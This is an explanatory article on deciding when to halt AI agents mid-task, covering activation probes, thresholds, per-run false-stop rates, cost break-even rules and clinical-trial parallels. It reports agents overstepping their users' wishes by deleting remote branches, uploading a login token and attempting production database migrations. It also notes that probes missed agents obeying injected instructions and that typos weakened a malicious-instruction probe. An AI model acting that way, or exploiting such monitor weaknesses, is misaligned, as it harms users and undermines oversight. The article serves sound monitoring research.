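# When to halt an AI agent mid-task using evidence from its internal states

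## What a monitor sees and what it can decide

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database. Some attempts fail after using a lot of computing, and a few do damage along the way. A monitor is a separate program that scores an attempt in progress and can stop it. Some monitors read only the text that passes between the model and its tools. Others read the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes before producing each word. Deciding when to halt based on these readings is partly a machine-learning problem, but it is also a statistical problem that medical researchers have faced for decades when deciding whether partial results justify ending a clinical trial early.

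### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to final outcome. Papers also call it a trajectory, episode or rollout. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows during a run, and other agents are built around the same loop. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model processes the prompt and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of another tool call, which may take hundreds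 of calls.

The prompt grows as the run continues, so at step 40 the model is still processing the original request and everything that has happened since, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space. Much of what a run produces is not text. By the time a coding agent writes its closing message, it may have edited dozens of files, and halting it prevents further edits but does not undo earlier ones.

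A language model is a stack of layers. For every token the model processes, each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list. The model uses the last layer's list to compute probabilities for the next token. These lists are the model's internal states, also called activations or hidden states. The model computes them anyway, so whoever runs it can copy them without a second pass, but people who can reach it only through a company's public interface usually can't get them.

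A probe turns one of these lists into a score. In the simplest and commonest design it is a linear classifier: it multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With h₁ to hₙ for the internal state, w₁ to wₙ for the weights and b for a constant, the score is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b))).

A fitting procedure adjusts the weights on recorded runs with known outcomes until runs that later failed tend to score higher than runs that later succeeded. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, built probes of this kind for agents playing a crafting game and shopping in a simulated web store. They trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, using the internal state from a single layer at the last token of the agent's action.

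Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model computes its internal states from the text in front of it, so they cannot carry information about the outcome that the full text lacks. A probe may get at that information more easily or with less computation. The alternative is to train a second language model to read the text. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with small models that read the agent's three most recent actions and their results, which lets them monitor agents whose internal states they cannot access. Both approaches leave the same problem of deciding what to do with the score.

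### Three decisions and four outcomes

A check is a point at which the monitor scores the partial run, meaning what has happened so far, and may act on the score. Ruan and colleagues placed a check after each of the first six rounds, and Liang and colleagues placed theirs at tool steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. At each check, the monitor can let the run continue, escalate, or stop the run. Escalating means handing the case to something slower and better informed, such as a person or a stronger model, or making the agent change its approach.

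There are two reasons to stop a run. A futility stop halts a run that is unlikely to succeed, to save money and time. A harm stop halts a run that seems about to do something unsafe, or is already doing it. Most of the agent experiments with probes concern futility, while *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) lists safety monitoring as a common production use of probes.

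Leaving escalation aside, every run lands in one of four cells.

| | Left alone, the run would fail or do harm | Left alone, the run would succeed and stay harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops it | Correct stop | False stop |
| The monitor lets it finish | Missed stop | Correct continuation |

An escalated run also ends up in one of these cells once the reviewer decides, and the review takes additional time and effort.

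Nobody can observe how a halted run would have ended, so researchers can't count a monitor's false stops in live use. Instead they use replay, which means recording runs to completion, noting the outcomes, and then working out where the monitor would have stepped in. Liang and colleagues replayed 425 runs of a coding agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, of which 306 had succeeded and 119 had failed. Their percentages work out to 6 correct stops, 3 false stops, 113 missed stops and 303 correct continuations.

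Two rates summarise such a table. The false-stop rate is the share of good runs that the monitor halts at any check, here 3 of 306, or 1%. Success retention is one minus that rate, or 99%. The share of bad runs that the monitor halts, which Liang and colleagues call failure capture, is 6 of 119, or 5%. This monitor rarely stops a run, so it leaves nearly all the waste in place. Even so, 3 of its 9 stops were mistakes, which is compatible with a 1% false-stop rate because that rate is a share of good runs, not of stops. When good runs outnumber bad ones and the monitor catches few of the bad ones, a sizeable share of its stops will hit good runs.

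### Ranking runs and drawing a line

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and the monitor stops any run whose score reaches it. Ten invented runs illustrate how a threshold works and how it relates to AUROC, the metric that papers on probes report most often. Runs A to D fail and runs E to J succeed, and the monitor scores each run at three checks.

| Run | Outcome | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Highest score |
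|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | fails | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| C | fails | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | fails | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| E | succeeds | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| F | succeeds | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| G | succeeds | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| H | succeeds | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| I | succeeds | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
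| J | succeeds | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Take the first check alone. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a bad run and S⁻ that of a good one. Four bad runs and six good ones make 24 pairs. Run A outscores all six good runs, B and C outscore five each, and D outscores three. That is 19 pairs out of 24, an AUROC of 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

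That calculation doesn't use a threshold, and the same ranking supports very different policies. With the threshold at 0.50, the first check stops A, B and C, which are three of the four bad runs, but it also stops E, for a false-stop rate of one in six. An operator who cannot accept any false stops has to set the threshold above 0.81, which catches only A.

Gao stresses that an operator deploys a score with a threshold, not an AUROC. Only the few highest-scoring good runs determine how low that threshold can go, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many bad runs. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had just read a tool result with malicious instructions planted in it. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the instructions on at least one of ten attempts.

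AUROC also depends on which runs are paired. If A to D were attempts at a hard task and E to J attempts at an easy one, a score that only distinguished the two tasks would have a high AUROC. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that because the agent is already working on the task, a mid-run monitor has the narrower job of finding evidence that this particular attempt is going wrong. Within-task AUROC measures how well it does this by counting only pairs of runs of the same task by the same agent.

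### From one check to twenty

A monitor that checks a run repeatedly halts it the first time a score reaches the threshold, whatever the later scores would have been. Checking often helps catch bad runs, because a bad run is missed only if its score stays below the threshold at every check. However, each check is also another chance to halt a good run by mistake.

With the threshold in the example at 0.75, the first check stops A, B and E, the second stops F, and the third stops C and H. At each check taken by itself, exactly one of the six good runs is over the threshold, a false-stop rate of 17%. Across all three checks, the monitor halts three of the six, so its false-stop rate for the whole run is 50%. Run E is the most unfortunate case. Its score would have fallen to 0.30 by the third check, perhaps because the agent had recovered from a bad start, but the monitor had already stopped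 it.

Raising the threshold solves this but reduces detection. An operator willing to lose one good run in six could catch A, B and C with the first check alone. If all three checks must share one threshold, staying within that limit means raising it to about 0.80, which misses B.

How fast false stops accumulate depends on whether the checks reject the same good runs. In the example they reject three different ones, which is the worst case. Ruan and colleagues give the two extremes for a pair of checks that each pass 98% of good runs. Together the checks pass 98% if they reject the same runs and 96% if they reject different ones. With twenty checks the range is far wider, and Gao calculates that a 5% false-stop rate at each check becomes 64% over the run if the checks err independently. A false-stop rate measured at single checks is therefore close to useless for judging a monitor that makes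 many. The rate has to be measured per run, because the operator loses a whole run with each false stop.

### The parallel with clinical trials

Medical statisticians met the same problem when they began interim analysis, which means examining a trial's results before it ends. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives a real case for each of the main reasons to stop. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke ended for benefit once 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, because the treatment was clearly working. A trial of intensive glucose control after stroke ended for futility at 1,151 of 1,400 patients, and a trial of an Alzheimer's drug ended for harm at 557 of 1,650, after signs of liver damage. Stopping for futility or harm carries over directly to agents, but stopping for benefit has less of a counterpart,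 since an agent normally ends the run itself when it finishes its task. The parallel is also loose because a trial pools many patients and its board meets a handful of times, whereas a monitor judges a single run and may do so at every step. The board can also overrule the statistics. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from ICH, the council where drug regulators and companies agree common rules, recommends futility rules that the people in charge may set aside. An automatic monitor has no such board unless someone builds in a way to refer decisions to people.

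### Two names for the same mistake

Terms borrowed from trials can be confusing here. A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the evidence overturns it. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error is failing to reject one that is false. Whether a mistake is type I or type II therefore depends on the choice of null hypothesis, and the two literatures choose opposite ones.

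In a trial, the null hypothesis is that the treatment has no benefit. If the treatment works but the investigators stop early for futility, they fail to reject a false null hypothesis, which is a type II error. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial in which two interim checks for futility lower the chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to 78%. Such checks do not raise the type I error rate, and they can lower it, as they did in a simulated case in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*.

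For agents, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the opposite null hypothesis, that the run's final output is correct. Halting a good run is then a type I error, the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and their method limits the probability that this happens at any step of the run. They add that a user who cares more about missed failures can swap the two hypotheses, which makes missing a failure the type I error.

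Ciolino and colleagues rightly tell trial designers that a futility look alone does not inflate the type I error. An engineer who applies that to an agent monitor could conclude that extra checks do no harm, when each one raises the chance of halting a good run.

Papers on agents use their own terms. Ruan and colleagues write of false aborts, Liang and colleagues of false kills, and Sadhuka and colleagues of false alarms. Ruan and colleagues also use "recall" for the share of successful runs that survive, although a reader used to detection systems would take it to mean the share of bad runs caught. Under either convention, a "false stop" means halting a run that would have succeeded or stayed harmless.

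## Deciding what to halt for and what each mistake costs

False stops and missed stops rarely do equal damage. The operator wastes money on computing when a futility monitor misses a failing run, but may lose something that more computing can't restore when a harm monitor misses. Stops for futility and stops for harm therefore need separate error limits, and the operator has to estimate how much damage each kind of mistake would do before choosing either limit.

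### Why one limit won't serve both

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. A run like that may well succeed at its task, so a score that predicts failure could easily miss it. Training one score on a single "bad run" label mixes up failing at the task with going further than the user wanted.

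Halting a doomed run halfway through still saves the compute for the second half, but a stop meant to prevent harm must come while the harm is still preventable. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stepping in still prevents the harm. It trains a monitor with rewards that change as the run approaches the last of these points. While no risk is visible, continuing earns +1 and any interruption earns −1. Once a risk appears, asking for clarification earns +1 and stopping earns +0.5. At the last preventable step, only stopping earns a positive reward. These rewards teach the monitor when to stop but don't reflect how severe the harm would be, since missing the last chance to prevent it earns −1, the same as interrupting a harmless run.

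### The break-even rule for futility

Suppose a run will succeed with probability q if the monitor leaves it alone, finishing it will cost a further c, and a success is worth V. Letting it finish has an expected value of qV − c. Stopping it has a value of zero, because the money already spent is gone either way. Stopping therefore pays only if

q < c/V.

If finishing costs $1.20 and a success is worth $20, the operator should halt only when the chance of success is 6% or less, which means being at least 94% sure of failure. This limit falls as the run goes on, because halting saves less money. With 40 cents left to spend, it is 2%. The rule only compares stopping now with running to the end, so it leaves out the option of waiting for another check.

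In an invented example of the rule applied to a batch, an operator pays $2 each for 1,000 runs, 700 of which would succeed. A monitor that costs $20 in total halts 120 of the runs that would fail and 14 of those that would succeed, and each halt saves $1.20.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the runs | $2,000.00 | $1,839.20 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0.00 | $20.00 |
| Successes | 700 | 686 |
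| Cost per success | $2.86 | $2.71 |
| Value of successes at $20 each | $14,000.00 | $13,720.00 |
| Value minus cost | $12,000.00 | $11,860.80 |

The monitor leaves the operator $139 worse off, even though its false-stop rate is only 2% and it lowers cost per success by about 5%, both good results on the usual measures. The loss arises because 14 of the 134 halted runs were good, which is 10.4%, above the limit of 6%. If the monitor had caught the same 120 failures, it would have paid for itself only with six or fewer false stops.

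Some stops may not be worthwhile even when the average chance that a halted run was good is below the 6% limit. If the score ranks runs sensibly, those that barely reach the threshold are more likely to be good than the halted group as a whole, so the chance for some of them can be above 6%.

### The price hidden in cost per success

Liang and colleagues judge their monitor, StopLoss, by cost per retained success, which is everything spent on runs and monitoring divided by the number of successes that survive. Let g be the share of execution cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of execution cost, and r the false-stop rate. The monitor multiplies cost per success by

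(1 − g + m) / (1 − r),

which is below 1 exactly when g > m + r. The invented monitor passes easily, with g at 8%, m at 1% and r at 2%.

It passes this condition and still loses money because each lost success counts as $2.86, the average cost of producing one. That figure is fair for an operator with a long queue of interchangeable tasks, who can replace a lost success for about that much. If every task is a bug that somebody needs fixed, a lost success should be counted as V instead.

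The condition is easy to adjust. With total execution cost C and S successes, the monitor saves gC, costs mC and loses rS successes worth V each. Dividing by C, and writing K for the original cost per success C/S, gives

g > m + r × V/K.

In the example, a success is worth seven times what it costs, so the right-hand side is 1% plus 14%, or 15%, nearly twice the 8% saved.

### What StopLoss saved

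Liang and colleagues trained StopLoss on coding runs with known outcomes. They cut each run into windows of up to three recent actions and their results, and labelled every window from a failed run "abort". Windows from successful runs got "continue", or "deliver" for the last two steps. This gave them 61,315 training windows from 4,867 tasks. The main version's score is the average probability that five fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model assign to "abort". It generates no text, so a check costs about $0.00024.

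Liang and colleagues tested StopLoss on two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 4.6. For comparison, three general-purpose GPT models judged the Luna runs and three general-purpose Claude models judged the Sonnet runs, reading the same windows and estimating the chance of failure. The table shows StopLoss beside the judge with the highest AUROC in each setting. AUROC was computed among windows at similar levels of spending, so that a monitor could not score well just by detecting that a run had become expensive.

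| Tasks and agent | Monitor | AUROC | Monitoring cost | Good runs kept | Bad runs caught | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | StopLoss | 0.622 | $0.44 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | $33.20 | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Verified, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.561 | $0.44 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Verified, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | $127.13 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
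| Pro, Luna | StopLoss | 0.614 | $0.20 | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.657 | $15.36 | 86.8% | 29.0% | +59.3% |
| Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.579 | $0.30 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
| Pro, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | $34.59 | 95.3% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best ranking score in the study, 0.747, but it raised cost per success by 34.7%. Its stops avoided 16.0% of execution cost, while its checks added 44.9%. If the checks had been free, the same stops would have cut cost per success by about 12%. StopLoss didn't make better decisions on the same runs. It stopped none of them, and its 4.5% saving comes from the Luna runs.

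This is a strong argument for probes, which reuse numbers that the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. At that cost, m is negligible and only g and r matter.

The 4.5% saving is small in dollars. All 425 runs cost $28.44. Liang and colleagues' figures imply that StopLoss avoided about 7% of that, or roughly $1.55 after paying for its checks, and lost three successes. It therefore saved about 50 cents per lost success, so anyone who values a fixed bug at more than that would have done better without the monitor. The estimate also rests on few runs. In Liang and colleagues' full set of Luna runs on Verified, three of the eight correct stops accounted for 66% of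 the cost avoided.

On the Pro tasks, the drop in cost per success came with a much larger loss of good runs. With Luna as the agent, StopLoss halted 30 of 69 bad runs and 40 of 144 good ones, so most of its stops were mistakes. Liang and colleagues had set the threshold for a 5% false-stop rate, but that rate did not hold on these tasks. With Sonnet as the agent, StopLoss had a lower cost per success than Opus 5 but kept 98 successes, compared with 102 for Opus 5. If a success is worth more than about 1.7 times its average cost, Opus 5 is the better choice, even though its monitoring bill is more than a hundred times larger.

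### How many good runs to give up

The ratio V/K also helps in choosing a false-stop limit. Ruan and colleagues measured how many tokens their probes saved at four targets for success retention. Their best results came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model playing the crafting game. The last column below shows each extra saving divided by the extra percentage points of good runs lost.

| Good runs to keep | Tokens saved | Extra saving per extra point of good runs lost |
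|---|---|---|
| 97% | 31.6% | 10.5 |
| 95% | 45.0% | 6.7 |
| 92% | 56.6% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 60.2% | 1.8 |

If monitoring costs almost nothing, loosening the target is worthwhile as long as the number in the last column is above V/K. An operator whose successes are worth seven times their cost should loosen it only to 97%, while one whose successes are worth three times their cost can go to 92%. These figures are rough because the savings at the 97% target had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across repetitions of the experiment.

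Savings reported only for failed runs need converting before they go into such a comparison, because g is a share of spending on all runs. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues halted a run whenever the agent's own model predicted that it could not finish within budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, so g is smaller than that. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They describe this loss as minimal, but whether a loss of four points is minimal depends on V.

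The harm from a mistaken stop also depends on whether the task is restarted. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) set a 5% false-stop target for a monitor meant only to save money, and it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four coding models. That is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about three or four times its cost. When halted tasks were restarted, the paper raised the target to 10% and 25%, because a 5% target stopped too few runs for restarts to help much. Restarting also makes a higher target more acceptable, since a mistaken stop then adds the expense of a second attempt, but the task may still succeed.

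Restarting is not always cheap. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied simulated robot arms, where a false alarm means resetting the scene and trying again. They priced a reset at ten times the running cost of a typical successful attempt. Their break-even false-stop rate has the form

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false stop),

where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures caught. In their two main settings, 11% and 14% of runs failed. Even a perfect detector that caught every failure at the first step could afford false stops on only 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs. A real monitor that counted the steps since the robot last moved appreciably could afford 1.0% in one setting and had a rate of 7.25%. Monitors that read the robot model's internal states did worse: with thresholds chosen for 5%, one type averaged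 26.5%. None of the monitors was shown to be cheaper than never stepping in. The price of a reset is an assumption, but making the robot's running time five times as expensive relative to a reset did not rescue the step-counting monitor.

The factor p/(1 − p) means that the acceptable false-stop rate falls as the agent becomes more reliable. In the invented example, 30% of runs fail and the monitor catches 40% of them, so the highest acceptable false-stop rate is 1.1%, ignoring the overhead of running the monitor. If only 10% of runs failed, it would be 0.3%. The robot experiments fit this pattern. With weakened robot models, which failed more often, monitors reading internal states did better than never intervening on three of six tests.

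Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the case in which a halted run is easiest to replace, where an operator has a fixed token budget and many tasks to use it on. They simulated monitors of varying quality to find when stopping early would let the agent solve more tasks. In one setting, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they evaluated reached only 0.50 to 0.55, so they could hardly tell good runs from bad ones on the same task. In another setting, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

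### Pricing a harm stop

For harm, the comparison is between the cost F of a false stop and the cost M of a missed one. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) contains a short derivation of the resulting threshold, a standard result in decision theory. If the probability of harm is p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and continuing has an expected cost of pM. Stopping is cheaper when

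p > F/(F + M).

The futility rule is a special case in which a false stop costs V − c and a missed stop costs c, so the threshold for the probability of failure is 1 − c/V, or 94% at the earlier prices. If a false stop costs $20 and the harm would cost $10,000, the threshold for the probability of harm is 0.2%. The same operator should therefore let a run continue when it is 90% likely to fail, but halt one that has a 1 in 500 chance of causing the harm.

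Many harms are hard to quantify, and it may be easier to choose a threshold for acting and work out from it how bad the harm is relative to a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since the odds at 20% are one to four. An operator can likewise ask how likely a deleted database would have to be before halting the run seemed right. The answer should depend on how serious the harm is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code.

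An operator may still need a low false-stop rate even when the threshold for halting each run is low. Kramár and colleagues chose their probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. These weights apply to rates, not individual errors, so the rarity of attacks makes each missed attack count for more. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm on ordinary traffic, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

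Anthropic made a similar trade-off in Claude Code, with a monitor that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases. The monitor doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project, partly because version control makes such edits easy to review.

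A false-block rate of 0.4% per action would be too high if each block ended the run, because a run with 200 reviewed actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false block, assuming independent errors. Anthropic can tolerate that rate because the agent normally needs only one retry after a block. Blocking a single action makes F small, so an operator can act on weaker evidence of harm than halting the whole run would require. Warnings and rollbacks are also gentler than halting, but they can disrupt runs that were going well.

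Trial statisticians also require less evidence to stop for harm, usually in comparison with stopping for benefit. King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*, a law firm's summary, reports that the US drug regulator considers this the usual practice. The protocol of a trial of aspirin in kidney patients, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, tells its monitoring committee that stopping for harm should take less evidence. In *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) agree that this is probably prudent, but they don't think anyone knows how much less evidence is enough. They warn that early signs of harm tend to look worse than the final results, especially when a committee checks often, and that wrongly abandoning a good treatment harms the patients who would have received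 it.

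## Building a score from internal states

The break-even rules use the probability that a run will fail or do harm, which a probe estimates partway through the run. How much an operator can trust that estimate depends on the runs, labels and internal states used to fit the probe.

### Recording and labelling the runs

Ruan and colleagues recorded their agents in two simulated environments, TextCraft for crafting and WebShop for shopping. Three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B) each made 800 runs per environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 crafting tasks and four at each of 200 shopping tasks. The environments report success or failure automatically, so nobody had to label runs by hand.

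Each partial run takes its label from the final outcome. If a run fails after 12 rounds, its state at round 1 counts as an example of failure, even if the agent had made no mistake by then. These labels suit a futility stop because a probe fitted to many such examples estimates how often runs in a similar state go on to fail, which is the number the break-even rule uses.

Partial runs can also be labelled in other ways. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a partial run as bad only if the run fails within a chosen number of further steps. Increasing that number gave earlier warnings, but on two of the four benchmarks it could also reduce the share of failures caught, which the paper attributes to noisier labels. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the first critical error that the agent never corrects to separate sound partial runs from those already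 heading for failure. To detect harm, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fits the same kind of linear probe to runs labelled unsafe. It finds that internal states reveal the risk more reliably than the outputs of guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

### Choosing a token and a layer

A long partial run contains thousands of tokens, each with an internal state at every layer, and a simple probe reads just one of these states. Ruan and colleagues' probes read the state at the last token of the agent's action, which can reflect the whole history because each token's state depends on all the tokens before it. Mehta and Datta (2026) also use the last token in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, but they describe this as a convention that hasn't been proven to be the best choice.

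Ruan and colleagues chose a layer by fitting probes at a range of depths and keeping the best, which was layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 14 for Llama-3.2-3B and 28 for Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen-2.5-7B they did this on a separate pilot set of runs, which is good practice because choosing the layer on the test runs would make the probe look better than it is.

A probe that reads only one token is fragile. *Latent Undertow*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, added about three common typos to each message given to a single-token probe that detects malicious instructions. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe's detection rate fell by 12 percentage points, and recalibrating did not recover all of the loss. Combining several token positions reduced the loss to half a point or less when the typos were in one place, and to about four points when they were spread through the message.

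### Fitting the probe

Before fitting, Ruan and colleagues standardised each number in the internal state by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then chose the weights of the logistic formula to minimise

Σ −[yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)] + (w₁² + … + wₙ²)/(2C),

where sᵢ is the score of run i, and yᵢ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The sum penalises confident wrong predictions. The last term penalises large weights, and the constant C, which they set to 1, controls how strongly. This penalty, called regularisation, is necessary because an internal state often contains more numbers than there are recorded runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, for example, used states of 2,048 numbers. With that many weights and only a few hundred runs, a fitting procedure can usually separate good runs from bad ones perfectly by exploiting coincidences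 that will not recur.

Each round's probe is trained only on runs still in progress at that round. More than a third of the runs ended within two rounds, so later probes are trained on fewer runs and a different mix of them.

All runs of a task must stay on the same side of every split between training and test data. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, an agent attempted 100 questions ten times each and got 64 right every time and 23 wrong every time. A probe trained on nine runs of one of these 87 questions could predict the outcome of the tenth by identifying the question. To avoid this, Ruan and colleagues divided the tasks into groups and scored each group with a probe trained only on the others. A probe can still detect that an unfamiliar task is hard, and testing for this requires a different check.

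Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty without using test data, by splitting the training tasks again in the same way. They then tested the pipeline on inputs for which they knew what the result should be. A feature that encodes the outcome should give a near-perfect AUROC, while random noise or shuffled labels should give about 0.5. If shuffled labels score well above that, information is leaking from the test runs into training.

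### Replaying text and extracting states live

Researchers usually recover internal states after a run by feeding its recorded text back through the same model and copying the states it computes. This is called teacher forcing because the model processes the recorded tokens instead of generating new ones. The replayed tokens must match the originals, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the stored token IDs instead of the text.

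A deployed monitor has to read the agent's internal states during the run, from serving software that handles many requests at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes the difficulties of doing this in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. vLLM stacks tokens from different requests into one large table at each layer and changes the arrangement at every step, so the monitor has to work out which row belongs to which run. In vLLM's code for Llama-type models, the obvious place to copy the states from holds only part of the layer's output, so a probe trained on the full internal state would receive the wrong numbers without any error message.

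The probe's arithmetic takes almost no time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reads the last token's state at every layer and applies a linear probe in under 0.7 milliseconds, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. But copying larger amounts of data can add substantial overhead. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compare their own tool, DMI-Lib, with older methods. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares it with vLLM's built-in extraction feature. Gao measured the overhead of copying from a single layer.

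| Method | What it copies | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One layer (Gao) | One layer's states in a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.067% with eight requests at once |
| DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | Seven sets of values per layer | 0.4% to 6.8% |
| Standard PyTorch hooks (Yu and colleagues) | Seven sets of values per layer | 34% to 60% |
| vLLM's built-in extraction (ProjectDMX) | Hidden states | Prompt processing 20% to 42% slower |
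| vLLM-Hook, an add-on (Yu and colleagues) | Hidden states at every layer | First token takes 10 to 15 times as long |

DMI-Lib's developers produced every figure except Gao's, and they were testing competitors to their own tool. The large slowdowns come from copying far more data than a simple probe needs. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 megabytes for an 8,000-token text, while one token's state at one layer takes up about 8 kilobytes.

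Timing matters more for a harm stop than for a futility stop. The built-in feature that Schmitt-Ulms describes saves states only for the prompt, not for newly written text. An agent's action becomes part of the next prompt, so its states would be saved one step late, after the tool call had run. That delay is tolerable for a futility stop, but a harm stop would come too late to prevent a deletion. To get the states earlier, the harness can send the action back to the model as a prompt before executing it, which requires an extra request.

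Khatri's software can score text as the model writes it, but vLLM still produces at least one more token before a stop takes effect. Making vLLM wait for a slow probe also holds up every other request in the batch. An agent monitor can avoid both problems, because a tool call does nothing until the harness executes it, and the harness can hold the call until the score arrives. If the score never arrives, Khatri recommends letting the request continue when the probe monitors quality and aborting it when the probe guards against harm.

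Building the probe has a cost of its own. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a monitor repays it after

N = C_data / (s × C_run − C_mon)

runs, where C_data is the cost of collecting the data and fitting the probe, C_run the average cost of a run, s the share of that cost saved, and C_mon the cost of monitoring one run. If the data cost as much as 800 ordinary runs and monitoring is almost free, a monitor that saves 45% breaks even after about 1,800 runs, and one that saves 10% after 8,000. The formula omits the value of lost successes, so the true figure is higher.

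### How well probes predicted failure

Ruan and colleagues' probe had its best early result with Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. The signal took longer to appear in WebShop. With Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC was 0.591 at round 1, 0.896 at round 3 and above 0.92 later on. With Llama-3.2-3B, it stayed near chance for the first two rounds. Checking only at round 1 would therefore have worked well for one agent and badly for another. AUROC here also compares runs from different tasks, so these figures may partly reflect which tasks are hard.

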